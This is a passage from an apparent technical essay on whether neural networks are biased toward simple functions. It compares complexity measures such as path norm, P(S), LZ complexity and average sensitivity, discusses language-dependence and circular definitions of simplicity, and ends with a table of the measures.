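This standard is harsh because one bad case among hundreds is enough to fail a measure, so the breakdown by setting is more useful. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, though some based on the size of the weights rose with more data while the generalization gap shrank. Many measures failed to predict the effect of changing depth in most cases. Changes in width were hard to test because they barely affected generalization. Only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise.

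### When the score changes and the test error doesn't

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, changed the training procedure in ways that hardly affected the test error of a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. With gradient descent plus momentum, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, it was around 0.1 and went both up and down. Lowering Adam's learning rate tenfold brought it back above 100,000, and it then fell by four orders of magnitude. The path norm would therefore support three different conclusions about the complexity of networks with similar errors.

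They also prove that, in networks whose output doesn't depend on the overall scale of the weights, a suitable schedule of rising learning rates and changing weight decay produces exactly the same function at every step as ordinary training. The weights grow enormously under this schedule, so any score that grows with them is measuring something other than the function.

Other, less sensitive measures changed too little with the data. One standard bound compares the size of the weights with the amount of random noise that can be added to them before the network makes many training errors. It gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the networks' errors on the three differ widely. In the compression bound of Lotfi and colleagues, the complexity term stayed almost flat as the training set grew, and much of the bound came from the compressed network's errors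 on the training data. Zhang and Louis conclude that a tight bound need not explain why the original network generalizes.

The measure that did best in their tests is the probability P(S) that random weights fit the whole training set S. For m examples, it limits the error to roughly

error ≲ ln(1/P(S)) / m

If random weights fit 10,000 labels with a probability P(S) of e^(−1,000), the bound is about 10%. The bound ranked the three data sets correctly and rose smoothly as the researchers corrupted more labels. Its formula doesn't include the training algorithm, so it can't reflect any effect of that algorithm, and the estimate of P(S) comes from a theory of very wide networks. Louis also helped to develop the bound, so a test by another group would be useful.

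These studies don't show whether LZ complexity or sensitivity is the better measure. Jiang and colleagues mainly tested norms, margins, sharpness, capacity bounds and properties of the training process. P(S) measures how well an architecture suits a data set, not the complexity of a learned function, and it doesn't show whether they suit each other because both favour simple functions.

### Simple in which language?

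One objection to all the measures is that simplicity is a property of a description, not of the thing described. *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* summarizes a version from Mario Bunge (1963), in which a theory's complexity depends entirely on the language it is written in, so it would be indefensible to accept or reject a theory because of its complexity. Parity, for example, has a short description in a language with exclusive-or, but the longest possible description in one that only allows ANDs joined by OR.

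*Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity* (2020) points out that picking the simplest language requires a measure of simplicity for languages, which is the original problem again. If we pick the language on other grounds, those grounds matter at least as much as Occam's razor, and we should state them.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) offers a partial answer, using Nelson Goodman's word "grue". An object is grue if it is green until some date and blue afterwards. In a language where grue is a basic word, "all emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green" is in ours. The paper accepts that vocabulary can matter for a single prediction like this one, but argues that it matters less as learning problems grow, because description lengths in two programming languages differ by at most a fixed constant. This argument helps little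 with a truth table of only 128 bits, and it doesn't apply to formulas of ANDs joined by OR, because they aren't a general-purpose language.

In the report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith describes "simplicity realism", the view that simplicity is objective and that the various measures all track it imperfectly. He doesn't assume this view, and he notes that agreement between measures could have many explanations. The five functions above count against a strong version of it, because the measures disagree even on short, well-understood rules.

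Once we fix a measure of complexity such as average sensitivity, a function's score is a matter of fact, not taste. Parity scores 7, and random transformers mostly score low. But whether this makes them biased towards simplicity depends on which measure we choose.

### Avoiding a circular definition

Carlsmith also warns against what he calls trivial simplicity, which means high prior probability. If a function counts as simple because networks are likely to compute it, then networks prefer simple functions by definition. Occam's razor is substantive only if we define simplicity without using those probabilities.

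Some definitions in use come close to this. *Sometimes less is more* lists several, among them the number of linear pieces in the boundary between classes, low frequency, and the size of the smallest model that can learn a feature. Under another definition, a feature is simple if a linear classifier can read it from the network before training. The paper avoids choosing among them by using "availability", a term from Hermann and colleagues (2024) for how easily a network extracts and uses a feature. Availability works well for comparing architectures, but saying that networks prefer available features explains nothing, because a feature's availability is just how readily networks learn it. Training dimension and prequential description length risk some of the same circularity, since both are measured by training networks.

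To avoid circular reasoning, we need a measure that we can calculate without training or sampling the networks in question, and a prediction that could turn out wrong. The tanh experiments of Mingard and colleagues come closest. LZ complexity is defined without reference to neural networks, and generalization on simple targets could have stayed good under the weaker bias, but it got worse. However, the experiments can't show that LZ is the right measure, because most of the simple targets also had low entropy.

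Marty and colleagues also made a risky prediction about when networks switch cues, and it held up well. However, it is less independent because it relied on the learning curves of similar networks.

Defining simplicity independently still leaves open whether it helps on real data. Goldblum and colleagues argue that it does, because the problems people care about share a lot of structure and highly complex data are very rare in practice. But when Teney and colleagues optimized activation functions for accuracy alone, the best networks weren't always simple, which suggests that simplicity doesn't help on every task. Popular architectures are poor evidence here because people kept the ones that generalize, as the earlier *Neural Redshift* paper observes.

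A test to separate the measures could use functions for which they give different predictions, such as the equality of two bits and the majority of seven. Both functions have 64 ones and follow a rule. Their LZ scores are 28 and 70, and their shortest formulas have 2 and 35 terms, but their average sensitivities are nearly equal (2 and 2.19). If ordinary networks learned majority from fewer examples, predictions based on either kind of description length would be wrong. Parity and a random table would be a bad pair because the missing outputs of a random table are unrelated to the training examples, so every learner gets about half of them wrong.

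### The measures side by side

In this table, "rescaling" means changing a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights so that the network's function stays the same, and n is the number of input bits.

| Measure | Object measured | What it needs | Cost | What leaves it unchanged | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LZ complexity | Truth table | All 2ⁿ outputs in a fixed order | Small for seven bits, prohibitive for images | Rescaling; swapping 0s and 1s in the output | Misses rules that don't produce repetition |
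| Average sensitivity | Boolean function | Outputs on sampled inputs and their neighbours | Small | Rescaling; reordering the input bits | Ignores short rules such as parity; misses rare behaviour |
| Fourier degree | Boolean function | All 2ⁿ outputs | About n · 2ⁿ steps | Rescaling; reordering the input bits | One tiny coefficient can set it |
| Region count | Linear pieces or activation patterns | The weights and a chosen line, plane or volume | Moderate on a line, infeasible for the whole input space | Rescaling; multiplying the outputs by a constant | Counts slight bends the same as sharp ones |
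| Input Jacobian norm | Slope at chosen inputs | Inputs and derivatives | About one backward pass per output for each input | Rescaling; adding a constant to the outputs | Changes with the scale of the outputs |
| Effective rank | Matrix of weights or activations | The weights, or activations on a sample | One matrix decomposition | Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant | Changes under rescaling |
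| Representation dimension | Arrangement of a layer's activations | Activations on a sample | Distances between sampled points | Multiplying all activations by a constant | Underestimates high dimensions; uneven stretching distorts it |
| Training dimension | Task, architecture and starting point together | Training data and a performance threshold | Many training runs | Rescaling the finished network | Can't score a single function |
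| Two-part description length | Weights and training labels | A trained network and a code for its weights | Compressing one network | Depends on the code | A poor code makes a simple network look complex |
| Prequential description length | Learning procedure | Labels and the full training recipe | One training run per block of labels | Rescaling the finished network | Can't score a network without its recipe |
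| Local learning coefficient | Loss around a trained solution | A trained network and its data | A long random walk through the weights | Rescaling, in theory | Estimates depend on the settings of the walk |
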